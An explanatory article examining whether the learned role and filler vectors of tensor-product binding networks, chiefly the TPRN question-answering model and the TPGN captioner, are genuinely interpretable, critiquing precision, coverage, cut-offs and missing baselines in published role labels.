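# Are the learned roles and fillers of explicit-binding neural networks interpretable?

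## Roles, fillers and the ways a role can be interpretable

An explicit-binding neural network represents each item of its input with two vectors (lists of numbers) instead of one. The *filler* vector represents content, such as a word or a number. The *role* vector represents the content's place or function in a larger structure, such as the subject of a sentence or the third position in a list. The network combines, or *binds*, the two vectors into a single object and passes it to later layers. Most networks in use, including large language models, have no such division in their architecture and store information about structure in the same numbers as everything else.

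Researchers who designed several explicit-binding networks have examined the roles after training and reported that they correspond to grammatical categories or to the variables of a symbolic program. If they are right, a person can read part of what such a network computes, which would help people check an AI system's internal workings. But "interpretable" has several meanings here, which take a little mathematics to distinguish, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

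### The binding problem

"Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three words but describe opposite events. Suppose a network has one vector per word and represents a sentence by adding the vectors. With dogs = (1, 2) and cats = (3, 1), the two nouns sum to (4, 3) whichever animal does the chasing. Adding a vector for "chase" does not help, because addition ignores order. A system has to represent how things go together as well as which things are present, which researchers call the *binding problem*. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the same problem arises wherever arrangement carries meaning. For example, 4 − 7 does not equal 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" does not mean "if Q, then P".

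The same problem arises in vision. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes in it as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much a representation $Z$ reveals about which objects $O$ are present, beyond what the list of features $F$ already settles. This quantity is written as $I(O;Z \mid F)$ and measured in bits. For example, if the two earlier sentences are equally common, someone who knows only which words occurred is missing exactly one bit, and the sum (4, 3) contains none of it. In the image-recognition networks that Huang and colleagues tested, the single vector that summarises the whole image held less than half of the binding information, while the vectors for the separate patches of the image, taken together, held almost all of it.

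Giving every combination its own vector, so that dogs-as-subject and dogs-as-object become unrelated items, is a practical repair only when there are few combinations. For 10,000 nouns and 20 roles, it takes 200,000 vectors, whereas separate fillers and roles would take 10,020. The network also couldn't apply what it learned about dogs as subjects to dogs as objects. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider the number of combinations hopelessly large for natural language.

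### A sum of bindings

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a general solution. Bind each filler $f_i$ to its role $r_i$ and add up the results:

$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, which for two vectors is the outer product. This is a grid with one row per filler entry and one column per role entry, where each cell holds the product of that row's filler entry and that column's role entry. The sum $T$ is a *tensor product representation*, or TPR.

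Leave the verb aside and let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Then "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "cats chase dogs" becomes a different matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). To find out who is chasing, multiply the matrix by the subject role:

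$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the vector for dogs. This step is *unbinding*. It works because the multiplication scales each filler by the dot product of its own role with the subject role. That product is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, so the cats drop out.

This example is simple because the two roles are perpendicular and have length 1. If the object role is (1, 1) instead, the matrix for "dogs chase cats" has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by the subject role returns (4, 3), the useless sum from before. Smolensky calls this contamination *intrusion*, and its size depends on the lengths of the roles and the angle between them. A separate unbinding vector avoids it if its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here (1, −1) meets both conditions, and multiplying the matrix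 by it gives (1, 2) again.

Smolensky proved that such vectors exist, and that unbinding is exact, if each role has at most one filler and the roles in the structure are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. An object role of (2, 0) would violate independence. Both animals would be combined in the first column of the matrix, as (7, 4), and no multiplication could separate them. Vectors for $n$ independent roles need at least $n$ entries. With more roles than entries, unbinding is no longer guaranteed to be exact, although McCoy and colleagues note that it can still be highly accurate in practice.

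With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix is easy to read because its first column is the subject and its second is the object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a TPR reduces to a set of slots when each role has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Learned roles rarely look like that. Their values are spread over every entry, so no column means anything by itself, even when unbinding works perfectly. The tensor product also treats its two inputs alike, and Smolensky observes that one can use a filler to retrieve its role just as one uses a role to retrieve its filler. The distinction between content and structure therefore has to come from something other than the algebra.

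### Where a role gets its meaning

In the original method, the designer chooses a *role scheme*, a rule that gives each item its role. Smolensky discusses two for strings of letters. Under a positional scheme, the b in "aba" has the role "second". Under a neighbour scheme, it has the role "preceded by a and followed by a". Both are reasonable, but each fails to distinguish some inputs. If a network must hold the pairs "ab" and "cd" at the same time, positional roles make them indistinguishable from "ad" and "cb". Roles based on the neighbouring letter avoid that confusion, but the scheme that uses both neighbours does not distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa".

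When designers choose the scheme in advance, there is nothing to interpret. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) built such a system for bAbI, a collection of very simple stories with questions. They encode "John went to the office" as the tensor product of four vectors, which represent the relation "is at", John, the office and the time. From the facts that the apple is with John and that John is at the office, fixed tensor operations derive that the apple is at the office. The position after the thing's name means "where the thing is" because the designers defined it that way. They also assumed that a separate parser had already converted the English into this form.

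*Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2018) treats this as a drawback, since a person has to supply both the decomposition and the vectors. The paper's system instead trains small networks to produce the vectors from each sentence, using only errors on the final answers. "Mary went to the kitchen" might then split into Mary, is-at and kitchen, or in some other way that gives the right answers.

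*Learned* roles of this sort begin as arbitrary numbers. In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) write that their network's symbols and slots "have no meaning prior to training". A name such as "subject" is a *post hoc label*, which an analyst attaches after seeing which words receive the role. Smolensky had foreseen the difficulty in 1990. Some colleagues expected that a network with the right learning rule would find its own way to represent sentences. He replied, among other things, that somebody would still have to explain how the representation worked, and that observation alone had already failed to explain much simpler networks.

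An analyst can also supply the roles. McCoy and colleagues, like Zhang and McCoy, take ordinary networks that have no binding step and fit a TPR to their internal vectors after training. The analyst therefore knows what the roles mean, but not whether the network has anything like them. McCoy and colleagues expressly do not claim that the networks compute tensor products. An explicit-binding network certainly has role vectors, because its architecture computes them, but someone has to establish what they mean.

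### Five tests

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a network's internals by the evidence they need. The claim that a concept can be read off a layer needs a correlation, while the claim that disturbing the layer changes the output needs an intervention. The claim that one particular feature is the one responsible is stronger still, because the evidence has to exclude rival explanations, which neither a correlation nor a successful intervention does by itself. For learned roles, it is useful to divide "interpretable" more finely, into five tests.

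*Match* is the kind of interpretability that designers report most often. A role matches a category if the words that receive the role are the same words that people already put in the category. The comparison has to be made in both directions, because a role may go only to determiners (words like "the" and "a") and still miss half of them. The result also depends on which categories the analyst has in mind. For example, a role shared by the objects of transitive verbs and the subjects of intransitive ones looks incoherent to someone who learned grammar from English, but a linguist who works on Basque would recognise it.

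*Freedom from content* requires the role vector to be the same whoever fills the role. If someone can guess the word from its role vector alone, role and filler are *entangled*. Much of the practical appeal of binding depends on roles passing this test. Schlag and Schmidhuber describe a network that is trained without examples of Mary picking anything up and is then asked what she is carrying. A "carrier" role transfers to Mary if it is independent of the person, but may not if it also encodes information about someone seen in training, such as John.

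*Uniqueness* requires that no other labelling fit the evidence equally well. The matrix for "dogs chase cats" equals dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object, but it also equals (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 3) + (0, 1) ⊗ (2, 1), which uses neither animal's vector. In an explicit-binding network the analyst can look up which vectors went in, but a second copy of the network, trained from different random starting values, may learn different ones. Verbal descriptions are not unique either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a description that people can understand and that reproduces a circuit's behaviour to within a set error. One circuit has many such descriptions at different levels of detail, and the most trivial is the circuit itself.

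Researchers can test *effect on output* by replacing one role vector with another, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes as expected from the label. If the answer does not change, the label may describe a real property of the network that does not affect its output.

*Completeness* is the extent to which roles and fillers alone account for a network's behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it by a test that applies directly here, which keeps the variables named in the explanation, replaces all the others with values drawn from some baseline, and measures whether the behaviour survives. If a network fails, something other than its roles and fillers carries important information. The paper also warns that passing this test does not prove the explanation is the only one.

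An invented example shows that a role can be interpretable in some of these ways but not others. Someone trains a small explicit-binding network on stories in which dogs always chase and cats always run away. The network always gives the role (1, 0) to dogs and (0, 1) to cats. An analyst compares the roles with the grammar of the stories and finds a perfect match, with (1, 0) as the subject and (0, 1) as the object. Then the network receives "cats chase dogs". It gives (1, 0) to dogs again and produces the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), which is the same matrix it produces for "dogs chase cats". Binding has failed completely, even though the network performs the binding operation at every step. The supposed subject role matched the grammar on every training sentence, but it is not free from content, because it encoded only that the word was "dogs". Exchanging the two role vectors changes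 the answer to "who is chasing?" from dogs to cats, so the role does affect the output.

Suppose the network now has a side connection that carries word order straight to the output layer, and the output layer comes to rely on that connection alone. The network then answers correctly for both sentences. Exchanging the role vectors no longer changes its answers, so the roles fail on effect and completeness, although they still match grammar perfectly on the original stories.

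*A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in three real language models without explicit binding. The paper studied the models' "workspace", a small part of their internal activity that other researchers had proposed monitoring for safety because it can be translated into words. Such a monitor would have to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same concepts. A simple classifier could read an entity's role almost perfectly from the models' full internal state, but it did worse on the workspace than on a random slice of the same size. Yet in two of the three models, pushing the workspace along a fitted "role direction" shifted which entity the model named as the agent, while changing the underlying binding no more than control pushes of equal strength did. An experimenter who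 looked only at the models' answers would have concluded that the direction carried the roles, but a monitor that relied on it would miss a role assignment that the model represents.

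## Grammatical categories in a question-answering network

Palangi and colleagues built the Tensor Product Recurrent Network (TPRN) to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and afterwards labelled some of its roles with terms from grammar. They trained it on SQuAD, which contains more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about more than 500 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of words in the passage, so the network only has to predict where it starts and ends. The training data doesn't label words as nouns or subjects, so if the roles match grammar, the network learned grammatical categories without labelled examples.

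TPRN is a modification of BiDAF, a question-answering network with six layers. The first two layers each turn a word into a vector, one using its spelling and the other using GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors. The third reads the words in sequence, once from each end, and gives each word a new vector that reflects its neighbours. The last three compare the question with the passage and locate the answer. Palangi and colleagues replaced only the third layer, which consists of LSTMs (a standard kind of network for reading sequences), with one that performs binding.

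### How the network binds a symbol to a role

The new layer has 100 fillers, which Palangi and colleagues call *symbols*, and 20 roles. Each is a vector of ten numbers that training adjusts. The symbol vectors are the columns of a matrix $S$, and the role vectors are the columns of a matrix $R$. For the word at position $t$, the layer computes 100 *attention* values, one per symbol, and 20 more, one per role:

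$$a_S^{(t)} = \sigma\left(W_S\,w^{(t)} + U_S\,v^{(t-1)} + b_S\right), \qquad a_R^{(t)} = \sigma\left(W_R\,w^{(t)} + U_R\,v^{(t-1)} + b_R\right)$$

Here $w^{(t)}$ is the word's incoming vector, $v^{(t-1)}$ is the layer's output for the previous word written out as a list, and the other letters are learned weights. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The word's symbol vector is the sum of all 100 symbols, each multiplied by its attention value, and its role vector is the corresponding sum over the 20 roles. The layer then binds the two:

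$$v^{(t)} = \left(S a_S^{(t)}\right)\left(R a_R^{(t)}\right)^\top = S\,B^{(t)} R^\top, \qquad B^{(t)} = a_S^{(t)} \left(a_R^{(t)}\right)^\top$$

The $100 \times 20$ grid $B^{(t)}$ records how strongly the word uses each symbol-role pair. Later layers receive only $v^{(t)}$, which is $10 \times 10$.

Suppose a word has an attention value of 0.9 for role 9, 0.3 for role 6 and 0 for the rest. Its role vector is 0.9 times the vector of role 9 plus 0.3 times the vector of role 6. This is *soft selection*: the word has a mixture of roles instead of exactly one. The sigmoid treats every role separately, so nothing in these equations keeps the mixture small. Palangi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective for each attention vector $a$:

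$$Q(a) = \sum_i a_i^2 (1-a_i)^2 + \Big(\sum_i a_i^2 - 1\Big)^2$$

The first part is zero when every value is 0 or 1, and the second is zero when the squares add up to 1. Both are zero only for a *one-hot* vector, which has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The penalty is about 0.09 for two roles at 0.71 each, and about 0.6 for all 20 roles at 0.22 each. The training objective multiplies this penalty by 0.00001. The penalty applies only during training, and the finished network does not round the mixture to a single role when it answers a question.

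Palangi and colleagues deliberately left the choice soft, hoping to get the advantages of discrete symbols without the rigidity. The drawback is that a mixture can carry information that no single label captures. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) used a similar penalty in a network that approximates another network's internal vectors. Their approximations led to correct outputs 94.83% of the time with mixtures of roles, but only 81.71% after they rounded each mixture to its largest role.

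TPRN also uses only part of Smolensky's method. *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations* (2018) points out that TPRN's state at each word is a single binding. The layer never adds up the bindings of several words, so later layers have no sum to unbind.

The equations also treat symbols and roles alike, except that there are 100 symbols and 20 roles. When there are fewer roles than fillers, each role has to serve more words, which encourages it to take on a general function such as a grammatical one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) give this explanation in *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, which shares two authors with the TPRN paper. The designers' expectation that roles would be grammatical and symbols lexical therefore depends on how many of each they chose.

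### Six labelled roles

To label a role, Palangi and colleagues looked at which words select it. They rescaled each word's 20 role-attention values so that their squares sum to 1, and counted the word as selecting a role if the rescaled value exceeded a cut-off. They did this only for questions, and only for the half of the layer that reads from left to right. The paper's main text labels six of the 20 roles. The table gives the counts they report or that follow from their figures.

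| Role | Label | Words examined | Of the words with the role, how many fit the label | Of the words that fit, how many have the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | determiner | all | 96% | 70% of "a", "an" and "the" |
| 17 | predicate (verb or adjective) | all | 82% | 4% of verbs |
| 10 | plural | "area", "areas" | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | subject | "he", "him", "they", "them" | 188 of 189 | 188 of 201 |
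| 7 | common noun | "Doctor Who" | 13 of 15 | 13 of 18 |
| 1 | question phrase | examples only | no figure | no figure |

The fourth column gives the *precision* of a label, which an analyst relies on to conclude that a word with role 9 is a determiner. The fifth gives its *coverage*, which the analyst relies on to conclude that a word without role 9 is not a determiner. The second conclusion would often be wrong.

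Role 9 has the best evidence for its interpretation as a determiner role, although Palangi and colleagues say they do not claim that it is the only one. The network assigns it to 76% of the occurrences of "the", 52% of "an", 46% of "a" and 36% of "its", but also to 8% of the occurrences of "of", which is not a determiner. A precision of 96% doesn't settle which label is right. "Function word" would score at least as well, because it includes every determiner as well as "of". Coverage has the opposite bias, towards narrow labels, and is higher for "the" (76%) than for "a, an or the" (70%).

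Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that this is a general problem. They took units of neural networks whose correct labels they knew, and made each label too broad by attaching it to random extra inputs until it covered twice as many, or too narrow by removing it from a random half of its inputs. Precision did not fall for any unit when the label became too broad, and coverage fell for fewer than half of the units when the label became too narrow. (They call what the table treats as precision "recall", and coverage "precision", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) Measures that combine precision and coverage passed both tests. One of them is the F1 score, which is $2PC/(P+C)$ for precision $P$ and coverage $C$. It is about 0.81 for role 9 and 0.08 for role 17, if we take the figure for verbs as the coverage of predicates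 in general.

Role 17 is therefore a doubtful case. Palangi and colleagues infer that it is semantic rather than syntactic because it goes to both verbs and adjectives, which occupy different places in English ("the girl runs", "the tall girl") but both state a property of the girl. But 960 of every 1,000 verbs do not have the role, so someone who used it to find the predicates in a question would miss almost all of them.

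Poor coverage is common in newer interpretability work too. Researchers now often analyse language models with *sparse autoencoders*, which express a network's internal vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned list. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a given feature, and counted how often the feature responded. Among 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, fails to activate when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. The other verbs in TPRN may similarly belong to some of the 14 roles that have no label. It is also possible that role 17 completely covers a narrower group of predicates that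 nobody has identified. Tian and colleagues' method would help test this, because it compares new texts with the examples that activate the feature and needs no verbal label.

### Plurals and subjects

For the other roles, the evidence comes from a few words. The rescaled attention value for role 10 is above 0.25 for every occurrence of "areas" and below 0.25 for every occurrence of "area". It averages 0.1 for both "he" and "him", 0.4 for "they" and 0.6 for "them". The pronouns rule out the possibility that role 10 merely detects a final "s".

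With 20 roles to choose from, however, some pattern like this is likely to appear by chance. If each role ranked the averages for these words at random, one role in six would rank "he" and "him" below both "they" and "them", and half of those would also rank "area" below "areas". Chance alone would therefore produce one or two apparent plural roles out of 20. The complete separation of "area" from "areas" is less likely by chance, but how much less depends on how much attention varies between occurrences of the same word, which Palangi and colleagues do not report. Testing more nouns would easily settle whether the pattern is due to chance.

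Even a reliable marker of plurals might have no further use in the network. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Only some of the features that mark plural nouns in this model affect the form of the verb when an experimenter alters them.

Role 6 has the most ambitious label, because the difference between subject and object is what distinguishes "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". Palangi and colleagues tested it on pronouns, the only English words whose form marks this difference. Role 6 received high attention in 111 of 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they", but in only one of 27 occurrences of "him" and none of 34 of "them". This strong separation doesn't show that the network tracks subjects and objects. "He" and "him" are different words with different incoming vectors,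 so the network can separate them without working out who does what to whom. The label needs a test on words that look the same in both functions. Zhang and McCoy built suitable sentences for their own study by filling the frame "the … will the …" with 77 names of occupations, any of which could be the subject or the object, but nobody has reported such a test for role 6.

Another weakness is that the cut-offs vary widely. Palangi and colleagues used 0.65 for role 9 and 0.25 for role 10. For role 6, the subject role, they used 0.52 to compare "he" with "him" and 0.18 to compare "they" with "them". If attention were close to one-hot, the rescaled values would lie near 0 or 1, and any cut-off between them would give about the same result. If a word's attention is spread evenly over all 20 roles, its value for each is 0.22. An occurrence of "they" with a value of 0.2 would therefore count as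 having the subject role, even though that is below an even share, while an occurrence of "he" with a value of 0.5 would not. Such different cut-offs suggest that the roles are much softer than "approximately discrete" implies.

Labels based on attention can also describe differences that the rest of the network never receives. Twenty vectors with ten entries each cannot be linearly independent, so some changes in the 20 attention values cancel out in the weighted sum and leave the role vector unchanged.

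The network assigns Role 1 to the opening words of questions, such as "how many teams", "what honorary title" and "what was the American". Palangi and colleagues interpret these as approximations of phrases that combine a question word with a property the answer must have, which would be useful information for a system that has to find answers. "How many teams" is such a phrase, but "what was the American" is not a phrase in any ordinary grammar. A role that only marked the start of a question would include both.

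### Doctor Who and the Stanford tagger

Palangi and colleagues claim that TPRN's roles correct the Stanford tagger, a program that labels each word of a text with its part of speech. Their test concerns Doctor Who, a television character who appears many times in the SQuAD questions. "Doctor Who" is a proper noun in "the first Doctor Who serial", because it names one particular thing, but a common noun in "does the first Doctor Who see…", because there are several Doctors. They found that TPRN assigns role 7 to the common-noun uses.

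The table contains 18 common nouns and 167 proper nouns. The tagger mislabels 9 of the common nouns and 37 of the proper nouns, for a total of 46 errors. Role 7 misclassifies 5 common nouns and 2 proper nouns, for a total of 7. The tagger is a weak baseline, since labeling every noun as proper would produce only 18 errors. Role 7 still does better than that, mostly because it classifies 13 of the 18 common nouns correctly.

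The text of the paper then gives different numbers for the common nouns of the form "the *n*th Doctor Who". It reports 19 of them, but the table has only 18 common nouns of any form. According to the text, the tagger was wrong on 11 and the network was right on all 11, while in the table the tagger was wrong on 9 and the network was right on 8 of those. The published version has the same discrepancy. It is too small to reverse the result, but it matters because there are so few cases.

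A larger problem is that Palangi and colleagues labelled role 7 and tested it on the same phrase. The tagger has to choose among dozens of tags for every word in any text, whereas they labelled role 7 because it fit this one distinction on these 185 occurrences. A fair comparison would use half of the occurrences to choose the role and its cut-off and the other half to count errors, or would test whether role 7 also identifies common nouns such as "teacher". A simpler description of the role could also explain much of the result. The left-to-right half of the layer reaches "Doctor Who" before it reaches the next word, so it can't use the presence of "serial" and has to rely on what came earlier. The common nouns usually follow ordinal numbers such as "first" and "second", so the role may just mark words after an ordinal.

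Palangi and colleagues report two more comparisons. The tagger labels the "Who" in "Doctor Who" as a question word in all 167 cases. TPRN does not assign role 1, the role for question phrases, to that "Who" in 81% of them, but does assign it to all 30 genuine question words in the same questions. In "Who is the producer of Doctor Who?", only the first "Who" has the role. These results are better evidence than a single percentage would be, because they cover both words that should have the role and words that should not. But role 1 occurs near the start of questions, while the name usually comes later, so the network could get these cases right without representing "Who" as part of a name. In the remaining 19%, about 32 cases, the name does have role 1. Palangi and colleagues attribute this to an earlier question word whose phrase extends as far as the name. That may be correct, but it means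 that the label for role 1 would fit whether or not the name had the role.

The other comparison shows that ignoring coverage can mislead. In four of five occurrences of "to Doctor Who", the tagger mistakes "Doctor" for a verb. TPRN gives "Doctor" almost no attention for role 17, the predicate role, in any of the five, and Palangi and colleagues conclude that it avoids the mistake. But only 4% of verbs have role 17. Even if all five were verbs and the network treated them as verbs, the chance that none would have the role would be $0.96^5$, or about 82%. The absence of role 17 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the network takes "Doctor" for a verb.

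### What the symbols stand for

Palangi and colleagues expected the 100 symbols to stand for word meanings. They calculated the mixed symbol vector for each of 120,950 words in the validation set, found the individual symbol closest to it, and inspected the words closest to each symbol. Some of the groups are easy to name. The words closest to symbol 27 include "printmaker", "composer", "mathematician", "guitarist" and "chemist", and they call it "occupation". Symbol 11 is the closest symbol to forms of the verb "to be", including 93% of the occurrences of "is" and 98% of "be". Other groups are less coherent. The word closest to symbol 6, the "geopolitical unit" symbol, is "abolished", and "flexibility" appears in the list among Australia, Belgium and Scotland.

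Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) list more symbols in a supplement to *Deep Learning of Grammatically-Interpretable Representations Through Question-Answering*, an earlier version of the paper. Symbol 29 has the opposite fault to role 17. They call it the "month of the year" symbol because it attracts at least some occurrences of ten of the twelve months, including every "March" and every "June". Yet only two of the 30 words closest to it are months. Seventeen are years, such as 1862, and others include "kilometre", "slavery" and "Rhine". Symbol 36 attracts most occurrences of "a", "an" and "about", which have little in common except their first letter. Some symbols may group words by how they look, since the network also receives information about spelling.

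The paper acknowledges that some symbols have no identifiable meaning, such as symbol 2. Its closest words are "phrase", "wrong", "mean", "constitutes", "call", "happens", "the", "God", "nickname", "spelled", "name", "happened", "as" and "defines". A reader looking for a pattern could call this the "naming and defining" symbol, since about half of the words fit. The list for symbol 27 is only somewhat more consistent, with seven occupations among its eleven words. Without a rule for when a list is coherent, whether a symbol is judged meaningful depends on the analyst's ingenuity.

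The best evidence that the symbols are interpretable comes from "who", because the network has to give the same word different symbols in different uses. It assigns symbol 52 to all 1,062 occurrences of "who" as the main question word, and symbol 98 to 126 of the 169 occurrences that are part of a name. The evidence for labeling symbol 25 "relative pronoun" (as in "the actor who…") is weaker. The network assigns symbol 25 to 14 of the 45 relative pronouns and to no other use of "who", but it assigns symbol 98 to 26 of the 45. The differences between these three uses are largely grammatical, although the symbols were supposed to represent meaning, with grammar represented by the roles.

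Palangi and colleagues also tried to trace wrong answers to wrong symbols, which is what one would most want from an interpretable network. Asked "What type/genre of TV show is Doctor Who?", TPRN answers "Time Lord", which describes the character rather than the type of programme. The network had assigned symbol 52 to the "Who" in the name, as if it were a question word, and answered as if the question were "Who is Doctor Who?". Palangi and colleagues count four errors of this type among nine errors when the network assigns "symbol 25", a rate of 44%, compared with 9% when it correctly assigns symbol 98.

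The number 25 must be a typo for 52, because the example concerns symbol 52 and the table shows that no "Who" in a name ever receives symbol 25. The published version repeats the mistake. There were only nine errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 73%. The result is also only a correlation, since a confusing question could cause both the wrong symbol and the wrong answer. Palangi and colleagues did not test whether replacing symbol 52 with symbol 98 improved the answer, and they acknowledge that this kind of error analysis "is in its infancy". Still, it connects a label to something the network gets wrong, which none of the percentages for roles do.

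### Would an untrained network look similar?

Palangi and colleagues expect a match with grammar. They argue that good language networks should learn similar representations of words, just as good image-recognition networks tend to learn similar early representations of pictures, because these representations capture regularities that are useful for many tasks. Linguists have studied the same regularities for years. The paper calls the match approximate, which is reasonable for role 9, which misses some determiners, but less satisfying for role 17, which misses nearly all verbs.

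The paper interprets only one network, which isn't enough to support a claim of convergence across many. That would require training TPRN several times and finding a determiner role in each copy. Later work makes the general idea more plausible. For example, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that language models represent grammatical concepts in a shared way across very different languages. But a network can represent plurals without devoting one role to them, so this is better evidence that networks learn grammar than that any particular role label is correct.

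The paper also has no baseline to show how much of the match comes from training or from binding. TPRN starts with GloVe vectors, which already place words with similar uses close together, so it might give composers and guitarists the same symbol even if its own weights were random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this possibility for sparse autoencoders. They randomised the weights of language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, keeping the trained word vectors in one version, and had another language model describe the features. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models. The features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, whereas those of the trained networks became less tied to single words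 in later layers.

This finding casts doubt on the interpretations of role 9, which goes mainly to "the", "an", "a" and "its", and of the symbols that attract a few common words, but it does not refute them. Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and random networks when the models were small, and TPRN is small. A random network would also have trouble distinguishing the three uses of "who", because the incoming vector is the same and only the context differs. Still, a comparison with an untrained copy of TPRN would have taken little compute, since even training TPRN took only about 13 hours on one processor. A second baseline would apply the same labelling procedure to the LSTMs of the original BiDAF. If some of their units also picked out determiners with 96% precision, the match in TPRN could not be attributed to binding.

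### The price of the interpretable version

Palangi and colleagues state in the published paper that "no performance penalty need be paid for this increased interpretability". SQuAD has two scores, *exact match* and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. On the test set, TPRN has an exact match of 66.6 and an F1 of 76.3, and BiDAF has 67.1 and 76.8. On the development set, TPRN is ahead by about one point on both, so there is effectively no penalty. But these scores come from a version of TPRN with 600 symbols, 100 roles, longer symbol vectors and an extra gating mechanism copied from the LSTM, while all the labels are for the version with 100 symbols and 20 roles.

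In the earlier version of the paper, Palangi and colleagues report an exact match of 65.34 and an F1 of 74.86 for the smaller network, against 68.0 and 77.3 for BiDAF. They say interpretability came with "only a few percentage-point reduction in accuracy". The role statistics are the same in both versions, so the network with the labelled roles scored about two and a half points below BiDAF on each measure.

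That loss is still modest, and Palangi and colleagues had not re-tuned the settings that TPRN inherited from BiDAF. But they do not report what any of the larger network's 100 roles mark, so it is unknown whether those roles are readable. The larger network has as many roles as the interpreted network had symbols. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, each role then serves fewer words and is less likely to take on a general grammatical function.

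## Roles read by clustering and probing in other networks

TPRN has a list of 20 roles, so Palangi and colleagues could check which words use each one. Many later networks instead compute a new role vector for every word, and any two words can have slightly different vectors. Before analysts can count which words share a role, they have to group the vectors or train a second program to read them.

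The usual method of grouping is *k-means clustering*, in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It returns *k* clusters even if the vectors don't form distinct groups. Raising *k* also tends to make the clusters look purer, since with one cluster per word every cluster would contain a single part of speech.

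The other method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "noun", from a network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the network has a role for it. Zhang and McCoy observe that a linear probe performs the same operation as unbinding. Their probes recover subjects, verbs and objects from ordinary language models that have no role vectors.

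### Image captions

*Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes a network (TPGN) that captions photographs. For each word of the caption, one part of the network produces a matrix $S_t$, which is meant to represent the words still to come, and another part produces an unbinding vector $u_t$. The network multiplies them to get a filler, $f_t = S_t u_t$, and outputs the word whose vector fits $f_t$ best. If $S_t$ is a TPR, then $u_t$ retrieves the filler of one role and has the same meaning as that role.

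TPGN only unbinds, and nothing in its training forces $S_t$ to be a TPR. Chen and colleagues later proved that if a network gets the right fillers from a matrix by using linearly independent unbinding vectors, the matrix must equal a TPR of those fillers plus a remainder that the unbinding vectors cancel out. Any network of this design that succeeds at its task can therefore be described in terms of roles, but those roles may not mean anything to a person.

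Huang and colleagues looked at the 625-dimensional unbinding vectors for the first 1,000 words of TPGN's captions. An automatic parser found 17 parts of speech among these words. The space of vectors can be divided into 17 regions in which, on average, 76.3% of the words have the same part of speech. Since 360 of the words are nouns, the figure for regions drawn at random would be about 36%.

Grouping words by the word before them would be a tougher baseline. The part of the network that computes $u_t$ takes the previous word as input, and an English caption nearly always continues with a noun or an adjective after "a". This grouping might therefore also produce fairly pure regions, without any roles. Huang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

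They then clustered about 1.2 million unbinding vectors from the training images and checked the clusters on captions for 5,000 new images. With *k* = 2, one cluster produces nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives, and the other produces verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs. The first word of a caption can come from either cluster. Elsewhere, their counts add up to 37,939 of 39,488 words (96%) that fit this division. Putting every word in the noun cluster would score 70%. They chose how to group the categories after seeing the clusters, but with only eight categories and so many words, that choice can't explain the difference between 70% and 96%.

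The division is coarse, however, since it puts "the" with "dog". With *k* = 10, the same vectors look different:

| Cluster | Words that it produces |
|---|---|
| 2 | first word of the caption, 100% |
| 3 | second word of the caption, 100% |
| 1 | nouns 54%, determiners 43% |
| 5 | determiners 50%, nouns 19%, prepositions 15% |
| 7 | nouns 88%, adjectives 9% |
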